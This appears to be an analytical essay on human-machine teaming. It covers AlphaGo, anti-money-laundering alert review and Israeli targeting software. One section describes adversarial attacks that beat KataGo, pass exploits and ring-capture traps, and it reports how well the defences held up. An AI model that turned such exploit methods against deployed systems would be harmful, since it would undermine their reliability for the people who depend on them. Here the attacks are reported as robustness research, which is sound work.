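*Q* is the average result of the simulations that included the move, and *P* is the policy network's probability for it. *N* is the number of simulations from this position, *n* is the number that tried this move, and *c* is a constant that the engineers chose. *Q* is higher for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves that a skilled player would consider, and the bonus for a move shrinks as the program tries it. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it with the value network and a fast play-out to the end of the game, then included the result in the average for every move that led there.

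### Move 37

AlphaGo won the match 4–1, a result that King (2023), in *AI At War*, called even more remarkable than IBM's earlier victories at chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game (King's book places it in the third). Kahn (2019), in *Learning to love the bot*, reports that the move was so unusual that expert commentators at first thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

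The formula shows how a program that had learned from people could find a move that people hardly ever play. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the search has run 10,000 simulations. A conventional move with a probability of 0.4 that the program has tried 6,000 times has a bonus of about 0.007, while an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.01. If the two moves have the same *Q*, the search tries the unlikely one next. If the positions that follow are good for AlphaGo, the move's average rises and the search simulates it more often. All these numbers except the probability of 0.0001 are invented.

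According to Kahn, even DeepMind's researchers were puzzled about why AlphaGo selected the move. They had designed the procedure that found it but had not chosen the move themselves.

### King's charge of fetishism

Karl Marx used the word "fetishism" for a mistake he thought people in market societies make about goods. A loaf of bread seems to have value the way it has weight. Marx held that its value comes from relations between people, from how the work of the farmer, miller and baker compares with the work of everyone else who produces for the market. Because these people deal with each other mainly by buying and selling, they see a relation between goods where there is a relation between workers. He borrowed the term from religion, where people make an idol and then treat it as having powers of its own.

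King applies the idea to AI. According to unsigned seminar notes on his book, *AI, Automation, and War*, the ninth chapter attacks the fetishisation of AI and shows how hidden human labour supports systems that seem autonomous. AlphaGo is one of the chapter's cases. The notes quote King describing AI as "a manifestation of collective human expertise". On this view, anyone who says AlphaGo beat Lee is treating the product of people's joint work as if it had acted by itself.

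The people King brings back into the story include DeepMind's staff, including co-founder Demis Hassabis, and the professional player Fan Hui. Fan, the European champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then helped DeepMind look for the program's weaknesses before the match with Lee. King could also have counted the players whose games trained the first policy network, most of whom did not know they were contributing to a Go program.

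DeepMind's descriptions sometimes made the program sound human. Notes from Below's *A Basic Lack of Understanding* quotes DeepMind engineer David Silver saying before the match that AlphaGo's search was based on "something akin to [human] imagination". The comparison has some basis, since the search examines positions that are not on the board, but readers would not guess from it that the process consists of counting and averaging, or that people chose the constants. The article compares Silver's remark with a newspaper story from 65 years earlier that said an early British computer had "brain cells".

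Other writers make the point about hidden labour more generally. Richard Kirk, of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that an AI model appears intelligent only because thousands of people have already evaluated and shaped its outputs, while the machine gets the credit. He adds that executives, start-up founders, government contractors and media figures have a material interest in preserving this illusion. Urbanomic's *Machine Decision Is Not Final* notes that the Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, translates most faithfully as "humanmade intelligence". *Rengong* can also mean manual labour, and according to a Chinese saying, many products sold as AI involve more *rengong* than *zhineng*, or intelligence.

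Kirk's account fits chatbots, whose developers pay people to rate answers, better than it fits AlphaGo. After the first stage of training, AlphaGo learned from whether it won or lost its games, so no one had to rate its moves.

Johnson and Vera give an example in which leaving people out of the account changes what a result means. A magazine reported that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than a million miles in autonomous mode, with 16 accidents, none of which the cars had caused. It didn't mention the safety drivers, who sat ready in every car and took control relatively often. Without knowing how often they did so, nobody could tell from the accident record how safe the cars would be on their own. AlphaGo had no such backup against Lee, so its 4–1 result measures how well the program played by itself.

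### Builders and players

Lee also had many people behind him, including teachers, practice partners and the generations of players whose recorded games he could study. They helped to make him a strong player, but he chose the moves, and nobody says that his teachers won his titles. DeepMind's staff played much the same role for AlphaGo, so hidden labour alone doesn't show that the program lacked agency.

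The comparison with Marx fails for a related reason. A loaf has a market value only while people trade, but once AlphaGo was running, it would have kept playing at the same strength even if every engineer had gone home. King's evidence about labour shows who deserves credit for the win, but it doesn't show who or what selected the moves. The program selected them during the games, so AlphaGo was an agent in the weak sense of something that selects actions towards a goal.

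AlphaGo lacked agency in the strong sense. Lee agreed to the match and could have refused it, while DeepMind entered AlphaGo and set its goal. But this difference doesn't depend on how many people built the program, since a Go program written by one person could not have agreed to a match either.

King's argument is more effective against the word "team". According to *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, Jacobin's review of his book, he rejects human-machine teaming because it puts systems on an equal footing with human agents, when they are tools. Fan Hui and the engineers could agree on a plan, divide the work and blame each other if it went wrong, which makes them a team in the ordinary sense. A description that includes only AlphaGo and the person placing its stones would leave out almost everyone who coordinated with anyone else.

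One can accept all of this and still defend teaming. Johnson and Vera, whose work King discusses in the same chapter, stress that people usually set a system's goals, watch for anomalies and take over when automation fails. They conclude that engineers should design better machine partners, with more "teaming intelligence", meaning the knowledge, skills and strategies to manage interdependence. King takes the same unnoticed human work as a reason to stop calling machines partners.

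Hidden labour also matters more when it has to continue. King describes AI as a service that needs constant human effort, which is only partly true of AlphaGo. The rules of Go stay the same, so a finished program keeps its strength. The ambulance service's software, by contrast, would get worse within weeks if nobody entered road closures or recorded that a hospital had stopped taking stroke patients. An account that leaves out the people who maintain it would therefore mislead a manager about what the service has to keep paying for.

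### AlphaGo Zero and the work that remained

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, starting with random moves and playing against itself. DeepMind reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Anyone who had credited the program's skill mainly to the players whose games trained the first AlphaGo would have to reconsider.

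People still did a great deal of the work. They programmed the rules, decided to reward winning, designed the network and the search, chose the settings and supplied the computers. But this work set out how the program would learn, without giving it any examples of good play.

Wang and colleagues describe how this kind of training works in KataGo, a later program that anyone can download. A single network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to choose moves in games that KataGo plays against itself. Training then adjusts the move probabilities to match the search's choices and the estimate to predict who won. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so each round gives the network better moves to copy.

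KataGo's developer, David Wu, added a good deal to the program by hand. Its network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. These predictions speed up learning but are not used to choose moves. Another addition marks stones that the opponent could capture in a "ladder", a zigzag sequence that beginners learn early. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's modifications made its training several orders of magnitude more efficient than that of earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

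### The attacks on KataGo

King also argues that machine learning is brittle. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that it depends completely on its training data and that even the tiniest change in the environment or the data makes it useless. Go is a demanding test of this claim because the board and the rules never change.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It could make only legal moves. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, used that copy's network to predict its replies, and learned only from its own side of the games.

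The first adversary exploited a quirk in the scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected version.

They trained another adversary against this version, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

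This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary was so bad at Go that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

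Johnson and Vera quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns that when people hear that a machine has performed a task, they assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. The warning applies to KataGo, which could beat professionals at Go but miss that a large ring was about to die, something any human that strong would notice. Professionals and amateurs had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

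The attacks support King's view that such programs are brittle, but not his explanation. KataGo lost without any change in its environment, under the same rules and on the same board as in training. It was not useless either, since it remained far stronger than any human in ordinary games. The weakness also took a lot of computing to find the first time, because training the adversary used about 14 per cent as much as training KataGo. An ordinary opponent would probably never have come across it, but a determined one could exploit it repeatedly.

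### The defences

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions in which a ring was forming. He added more as online players found new versions of the trap. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, over nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual type was causing the problem. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each defence won. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

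| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries in the table all won by capturing rings of stones, though the shapes varied. Another adversary instead tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason, after which the rules stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

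The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the program trained over nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it fairly easy to protect a program against any one known attack, but the protection did not work against slightly different rings, which people found no harder to deal with. They suggested training against a much larger collection of attacks, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that produce more varied opponents. Their results go up to mid-2024, so they don't show that the problem is permanent.

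The ring attack also gives a person something useful to do beside a program that is far stronger than they are. In the override calculation for chess, the player did harm because most of her corrections to a strong engine were wrong. A Go club player who knew about the rings could step in only when one began to form. Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn the defence, so most of these overrides should be right, and each could save a game that KataGo was about to lose. The club player would rarely need to step in against an ordinary opponent, but could make a large difference against someone who knew the attack. The experiments tested KataGo only by itself, so they don't show how many games she would save.

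## Financial compliance: software that flags and people who decide

According to the seminar notes on *AI, Automation, and War*, King's second example of hidden labour is the software banks use to look for money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income). He discusses it in the same chapter as AlphaGo, together with Anthony Amicelle's research on how banks police their customers.

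A bank's software only flags suspicious activity, which people then have to investigate, whereas DeepMind's engineers weren't needed during a game. The bank's analysts spend most of their time dismissing alerts because the software is usually wrong, unlike freestyle chess players, who occasionally overrode an engine that was usually right.

### PayPal's Igor

In mid-2000 the online payments company PayPal was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud, according to its co-founder Peter Thiel in his 2014 book *Zero to One*. PayPal handled too many payments for people to check each one. Another co-founder, Max Levchin, had a team of mathematicians study the fraudulent transfers, and engineers then wrote software that cancelled suspect payments automatically. Thiel writes that the thieves noticed and changed their tactics within an hour or two.

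The new tactics fooled PayPal's analysts less easily than they fooled the program, so Levchin's team rewrote it. The new version flagged the most suspicious payments on a screen, and an analyst decided whether each was genuine. The team called it Igor, after a Russian fraudster who had boasted that PayPal would never stop him.

Thiel credits Igor with PayPal's first quarterly profit, in early 2002, a year after a quarterly loss of $29.3 million. He concluded that computers complement people instead of replacing them. He later co-founded Palantir, which applied the same approach to intelligence and military data.

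Thiel's evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and PayPal changed in many other ways during those two years. He had also built a business on the conclusion. The thieves beat a program that stayed the same until an engineer rewrote it, which doesn't show that they would have beaten one that kept learning from new frauds. But his explanation is plausible, since the people who attacked KataGo also won by finding a blind spot in a fixed program.

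Igor, which was used against fraud, is an uncertain guide to money laundering because missed cases of laundering are harder to discover. A cardholder who sees a strange charge complains, so the company soon learns which payments were fraudulent. Kreller Group (2019), a firm that sells background investigations, describes how card issuers' models learn a customer's habits over many transactions and stop flagging harmless purchases. In money laundering, the sender and the receiver both want the payment to go through, so nobody complains and the bank may never find out that it let a criminal payment pass.

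### From alert to report

Governments require banks to look for such payments anyway. According to Amicelle's *Financial crime and surveillance*, the policy dates from 1989, when governments set up the Financial Action Task Force to coordinate it, and more than 200 countries and jurisdictions now formally apply it. Banks are "reluctant partners" because they must police the payments they are in business to process.

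Banks still use two older methods of detection alongside the software. Branch staff report customers who behave oddly at the counter, for instance by seeming nervous, and analysts regularly review the accounts of the roughly one per cent of customers with high risk scores. The software made it possible to check all customers' payments continuously. Amicelle found that these programs mainly follow basic if-then rules, which makes most of them much simpler than public talk about AI suggests.

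In a hypothetical case, a florist in the United States deposits $9,000 in cash in her account on each of four days in one week.

1. **Rule or model.** American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the florist's bank has a rule that looks for customers who keep paying in slightly less. Another bank might use a machine-learning model that compares her with similar shops.
2. **Score.** The system adds points for the cash, for the repeated amounts and for the sudden rise in deposits. The florist scores 82 out of 100.
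3. **Alert.** The bank's managers have set the threshold at 75, so the case goes into a queue.
4. **Review.** An analyst sees that the deposits came in the week of Valentine's Day and that the same thing happened last year. He closes the alert and records his reason. If the shop had been shut for repairs that week, he would have passed the case on.
5. **Case file.** For a case that goes further, an investigator gathers the transactions, the identity documents and any links to other accounts, and writes an explanation of what looks wrong.
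6. **Report.** If the suspicion remains, the bank reports it to the national financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects such reports. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A bank there normally has 30 days to file and must not tell the customer.
7. **Feedback.** The bank uses the analysts' decisions to adjust its rules or retrain its model.

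In Amicelle's account, the software makes recommendations and an analyst checks further before making the final decision. The software is therefore a decision-support system rather than an autonomous one.

The feedback step trains the software to predict what analysts will report, which may differ from what is criminal. If analysts habitually clear alerts about florists in February, a launderer who owns a flower shop becomes harder to catch. The feedback also leaves out criminal payments that never raised an alert.

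People outside the alert queue also catch many cases. *Why the Anti-Financial Crime Community Is Strongly Positioned* (ACAMS Today, 2017) reported that system alerts identified only 50 per cent of money laundering and terrorist financing cases. That figure can only cover cases that someone eventually discovered, since nobody has a count of the rest.

### A thousand illicit payments in a million

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a month, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its software flags 90 per cent of the illicit payments and 2 per cent of the lawful ones. It therefore raises 900 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its 20,880 alerts are correct. Most alerts are false, even though the software flags few lawful payments, because lawful payments outnumber illicit ones by 999 to 1.

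If a review takes 20 minutes and an analyst spends six hours a day on reviews, she reviews 18 alerts a day. The bank needs 58 analysts, working 20 days each, to clear the month's queue. In a five-day week, each analyst sees about four illicit payments among 90 alerts. Fitts's group warned about this kind of monitoring. A manager will find it hard to tell whether an analyst does it well, because one who closed every alert without reading it would be right almost 96 per cent of the time.

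Only 2 per cent of alerts led to a suspicious activity report, according to a 2018 Reuters article cited by Kreller Group. Such a report is not proof of a crime, so the share of alerts that lead to a real criminal could be even smaller.

The bank can shorten the queue by raising the threshold. Suppose the software then flags 70 per cent of illicit payments and 0.5 per cent of lawful ones.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
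|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Lawful payments flagged | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| Total alerts | 20,880 | 5,695 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 4% | 12% |
| Illicit payments missed | 100 | 300 |
| Analysts needed | 58 | 16 |

The higher threshold makes the software look better to the analysts and saves 42 salaries. It also lets through 200 more illicit payments, which no analyst reviews.

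The override formula from chess helps explain what the analysts contribute. They override the software when they dismiss an alert. If a wrong dismissal costs the bank 50 times what a right one saves, an analyst should dismiss an alert only when she is more than 98 per cent sure that it is false. At the lower threshold, about 96 per cent of alerts are false, so an analyst who knew nothing beyond the alert itself should report all 20,880. Her value to the bank comes from what she can find out in 20 minutes, such as whether the flagged activity coincided with Valentine's Day. A bank that gives her less time, or punishes missed cases more heavily, gives her a reason to report customers she has hardly looked at.

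Neither the software nor the analysts could do this job alone. At the same pace, checking a million payments by hand would take almost 2,800 analysts, and 20,880 unchecked reports a month from one bank would be of little use to the police. The arrangement divides the work into stages, an approach that Vaccaro and colleagues found more promising than having a person and an AI answer the same question. But a bank can't measure how well the combination performs, because it doesn't know how many illicit payments both the software and the analysts missed.

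### Who sets the threshold and who answers for it

A bank's managers usually choose the rules and thresholds, sometimes with advice from the supplier, and regulators examine the results. American law makes the bank responsible for monitoring and reporting, even when it buys the software from another company. The bank's board must approve the compliance programme, and the bank must name an officer to run it.

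The U.S. Bank case shows how much can depend on the people who choose the software's settings. According to the US Justice Department, from 2009 to 2014 the bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring system and based the caps on staff numbers rather than risk. For a time, employees checked the settings by examining transactions just below the cut-off. Over one year, FinCEN later reported, between 30 and 80 per cent of the transactions checked led to a suspicious activity report, but the bank stopped the checks and kept the caps.

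In 2018 the bank's parent company agreed to pay $613 million to settle the resulting cases. Two years later FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. FinCEN said subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

The software at U.S. Bank worked as configured, and the analysts could decide only about the alerts they saw. The failure was that of the managers who set the number of alerts. An account of the "team" as only an analyst and her software would leave out the man whom FinCEN fined. This supports King's complaint that talk of teaming defines the team too narrowly. His word "hidden" needs qualifying, though. Customers may not see the analysts' work, but it is a large item in the bank's budget and regulators expect it.

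Elemetal, an American precious metals company, pleaded guilty in 2018 to failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering. Three of its traders had already been convicted over a scheme that bought $3.6 billion of gold from criminal organisations in Latin America. Kreller Group, drawing on reporting by the *Miami Herald*, writes that Elemetal's compliance officer had warned the dealers not to do business with a man suspected of drug trafficking. The warning had no effect. Kreller Group uses the case to argue for investigating the people behind a deal as well as its transactions, a service it sells. The case is better evidence that compliance officers need the power to stop a deal. Elemetal's officer had identified the risk but lacked that power, so better detection would not have solved the problem.

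Suppliers sometimes describe the legal position as less settled. Chartis Research, in an article written with the software company Silent Eight, reports uncertainty over who is responsible when an AI system misses a risky transaction or wrongly flags a lawful one. A bank and its supplier may well dispute which of them should bear the loss, but that dispute is separate from the bank's duty to the regulator. U.S. Bank could hardly have blamed a program for applying caps that the bank itself had set.

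### What better software has changed

HSBC has published unusually specific figures for a newer system it developed with Google. HSBC says the system finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its earlier one and raises 60 per cent fewer false alerts. If the bank in the example cut its false alerts by 60 per cent and still caught 900 illicit payments, it would have 8,892 alerts a month, nine out of ten of them still false, and would need about 25 analysts instead of 58.

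The figures come from HSBC and Google, and both companies benefit from them. HSBC has to convince regulators that it is vigilant, and Google sells the technology to other banks. The detection figure also counts suspicious activity, without showing how much of it turned out to be criminal. An older figure has the same limitation. Kreller Group reports that an AI system FinCEN introduced in 1993 flagged 400 potential laundering incidents, worth about $1 billion, in two years.

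Some Western countries receive tens of millions of reports on financial transactions a year, including several hundred thousand about suspicious ones. Amicelle judges the result to be everyday mass surveillance that falls far short of its crime-fighting aims and has few if any consequences for the existing financial order. If this is right, a system could cut false alerts sharply and still make little difference to crime.

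### AI agents as "digital workers"

Software companies now sell AI agents that take over part of the analyst's review, and some present these products as staff. WorkFusion, an American company, calls its products "digital workers" and gives them first names such as Tara and Evelyn. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication*, another article written with Silent Eight, places such agents in a third stage of alert review, after manual checking and scoring systems.

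Besides assigning a score, an agent of this kind can collect a customer's history, search outside sources and draft the report to the authorities. In one research design, separate agents plan the investigation, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check the draft against the rules. A human investigator then revises the draft. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, and the AI company Anthropic have developed a Financial Crimes AI Agent that is supposed to shorten investigations from weeks to days, or to hours in low-risk cases. Those times are promises about the product and would need independent results to support them.

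The main risk depends on whether the agent only prepares a case or can also close it. Suppose the bank in the example lets an agent close alerts by itself, and it closes 90 per cent of the false alerts but also 5 per cent of the true ones. The analysts' queue shrinks from 20,880 alerts to 2,853, of which 30 per cent are true, so the work is far less tedious. But the agent has also closed 45 alerts about illicit payments that no analyst has looked at.

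To find these mistakes, somebody has to check a sample of the 18,027 alerts the agent closed. Only one in 400 is a mistake, so an analyst who checked 400 at random would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none. She would need to check about 1,200 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would take more than three months at the old pace. A bank that cuts its staff in proportion to the shorter queue will not have enough people to do this checking.

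The name "digital worker" makes this drawback easy to overlook. A manager who hires a junior analyst can ask her why she closed an alert, and can discipline or retrain her. An agent can also produce a reason, but the bank remains answerable for every alert the agent closes. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, tells compliance chiefs that AI "cannot own decisions" and that a bank cannot present it to examiners as the responsible party. The company warns against systems in which automated outputs drive decisions without a person formally approving them or having a way to challenge them.

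### What regulators ask for

In a joint statement in 2018, FinCEN and four other American agencies that regulate banks encouraged them to experiment with innovations such as AI. As Kreller Group recounts, the agencies said they would not criticise a bank because a trial failed, or take action against it merely because the trial exposed gaps in its existing monitoring. The second promise matters because a bank that tests a better detector may discover what its old one missed. The statement did not release banks from their duty to monitor and report.

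Banks also have to show that their models work. Carl Case, a consultant at the accounting firm EY, told GARP (2023), an association of risk managers, that AI tools generally undergo periodic validation. The validators are another group of people involved in the work behind each alert. They test the accuracy of a system's inputs, processing and outputs, and usually expect thorough documentation of how the bank developed and uses the tool.

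An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 lets banks use AI in decisions about customers but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they refuse or drop a customer. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. The rule addresses harm to customers, which counts of analysts and alerts don't measure. AlgorithmWatch's podcast series *False Positives* (2025) describes how Atilio Andrade in Spain and Koffi Agodjro in France had to fight their banks after losing their accounts. The series found that automated systems played a significant part in some such cases.

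The regulation does not specify how many decisions a person can approve in a day before their intervention stops being meaningful. It also does more to protect customers whom a bank wrongly suspects than to guard against criminals whom the bank misses. If an agent mistakenly closes an alert about a launderer, the launderer keeps his account and has no reason to complain.

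## Israeli targeting software: the human's share of the decision

The Israeli army has used software in Gaza that flags buildings and people as possible targets for air strikes. The army says that people decide whether to attack, but intelligence officers who worked with the software say that this decision was often a formality. This dispute is relevant to the fourth assumption behind teaming, that the human leads.

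### Sariel's bottleneck

*The Human-Machine Team* came out in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." In *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail* (2024), Davies and McKernan named the author as Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency. The electronic edition could be traced to a private Google account in his name.

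Sariel was trying to solve a shortage of targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* cites intelligence officers who said that the Israeli air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days of fighting in Gaza in 2021, and after three weeks in 2014. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* quotes Sariel's explanation that people are a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in approving them. Sariel wrote that people cannot produce enough targets per day, however many of them an army assigns to the work.

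He proposed a "target machine" that would combine images, phone records, social media connections and other data, and rate people higher if they shared features with known militants. His examples included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Humans would choose the features at first, and the software would later find more by itself. An army could then create tens of thousands of targets, while humans would still decide whether to attack.

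Sariel wanted people to keep making the decision without slowing down approval. An army can do both if it adds reviewers or gives them better evidence, but the easiest way to speed up approval is to shorten each review. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new AI system produced 100 in a day. Software can do much of the searching that made the old work slow, but somebody still has to check in one day as many targets as the army had at times produced in two years.

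Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024. In his statement, reported in Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024), he said the unit had collected and passed on detailed information about Hamas's plans before the attack of 7 October 2023, but that this had not changed basic assumptions in the unit and among its partners. This was a failure of warning, not of targeting, but it shows that people can misjudge a situation even when they have the information they need, and faster processing does not fix that.

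### Buildings and people

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures that the army says militants use. Lavender marks people.

In November 2023 the army said publicly that the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the army's claim that the system helped to reduce civilian casualties and critics' view that it was unproven. Unnamed intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the Gospel also recommended attacks on homes where suspected militants lived. In those cases the building was formally the target, but the purpose was to kill somebody inside it, so a mistake about who lived there meant that the building was the wrong target too.

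The main account of Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham for an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. They described the process in the first weeks of the war roughly as follows.

1. Engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software compared these examples with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
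3. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, one senior officer said, the system marked 37,000 people.
4. An officer authorised the strike. One source said that he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each person, to make sure that the target was male.
5. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their family homes, where the air force bombed them.

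The sources said the army had previously used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that the software was right about their links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the evidence for each name. According to the sources, the people marked by mistake included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone.

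If 10 per cent of Lavender's 37,000 marks were wrong, it marked 3,700 people by mistake. This is a count of people listed, not of deaths. The real number of mistakes could be higher, because the senior officer said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and a sample taken at one threshold can't show the error rate at a lower one. +972 Magazine gives Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership as about 30,000. A list of 37,000 that was 90 per cent right would contain 33,300 militants, which is more than that estimate, although members of Islamic Jihad could account for some of the difference.

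### The army's answer and later evidence

The army rejects this account. According to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and described its software as information management tools that help analysts. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the army described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes the army's rule that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. The army also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

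Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, give a similar description in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024). They call the software's output "a very preliminary" part of the process, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room".

The army's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which an army officer, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The army could reply that such software only suggests names and that an analyst identifies the militant. In that case the disagreement is about how carefully analysts checked the suggestions, and the existence of a rule doesn't show that they followed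 it in the first weeks of the war.

The 20-second claim has weakened since 2024. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* report. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. They make the point in a footnote and give no other figure for how long a review took. The original claim was also narrower than many retellings, because one source was describing his own habit. A later article in +972 Magazine attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in general.

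Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes data that researchers found in May 2024 about another system, the software the Israeli military used to monitor evacuations. The military had put the data online, apparently by mistake. The software used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians remained in an area. Because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, many people could not charge their phones, so a full neighbourhood could look empty. Although the data doesn't show how officers used Lavender, it shows that a careful officer can approve a strike on the basis of a wrong number.

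RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use during the war. Banks, by contrast, feed their analysts' decisions back into their software. Without a similar process, an officer who noticed that Lavender had marked a harmless policeman would save that man, but the software would go on marking others like him.

### Automation bias

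Many critics fear that officers will show automation bias, trusting the software when they should doubt it. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

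Over-reliance on automation and aversion to it can both kill people. In 2003 faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved had a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues give the USS *Vincennes* as an example of aversion. In 1988 its crew shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's computer system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

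In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied reliance on AI with an experiment on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. The countries included China, Russia, the United States and several US allies, such as Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and something obscured part of the aircraft. After they answered, a "team member" usually gave them a recommendation. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the instructions said either that it had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. The participant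 could then keep the first answer or change it.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after the AI advised them. The table shows the estimated chance of a change at the lowest level of each kind of background, the level where reliance peaked, and the highest level.

| Background in AI | Lowest | Peak | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
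| Knowledge (score on two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested, and less often when they had done well during practice.

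The advice was sometimes right, so a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of bias. The participants also did barely better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds when guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. Every adviser was called a team member, so the experiment doesn't show whether the word "team" makes people more willing to accept a machine's advice.

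In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all the easier trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the other group 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated chance of about 8 per cent of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the others, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

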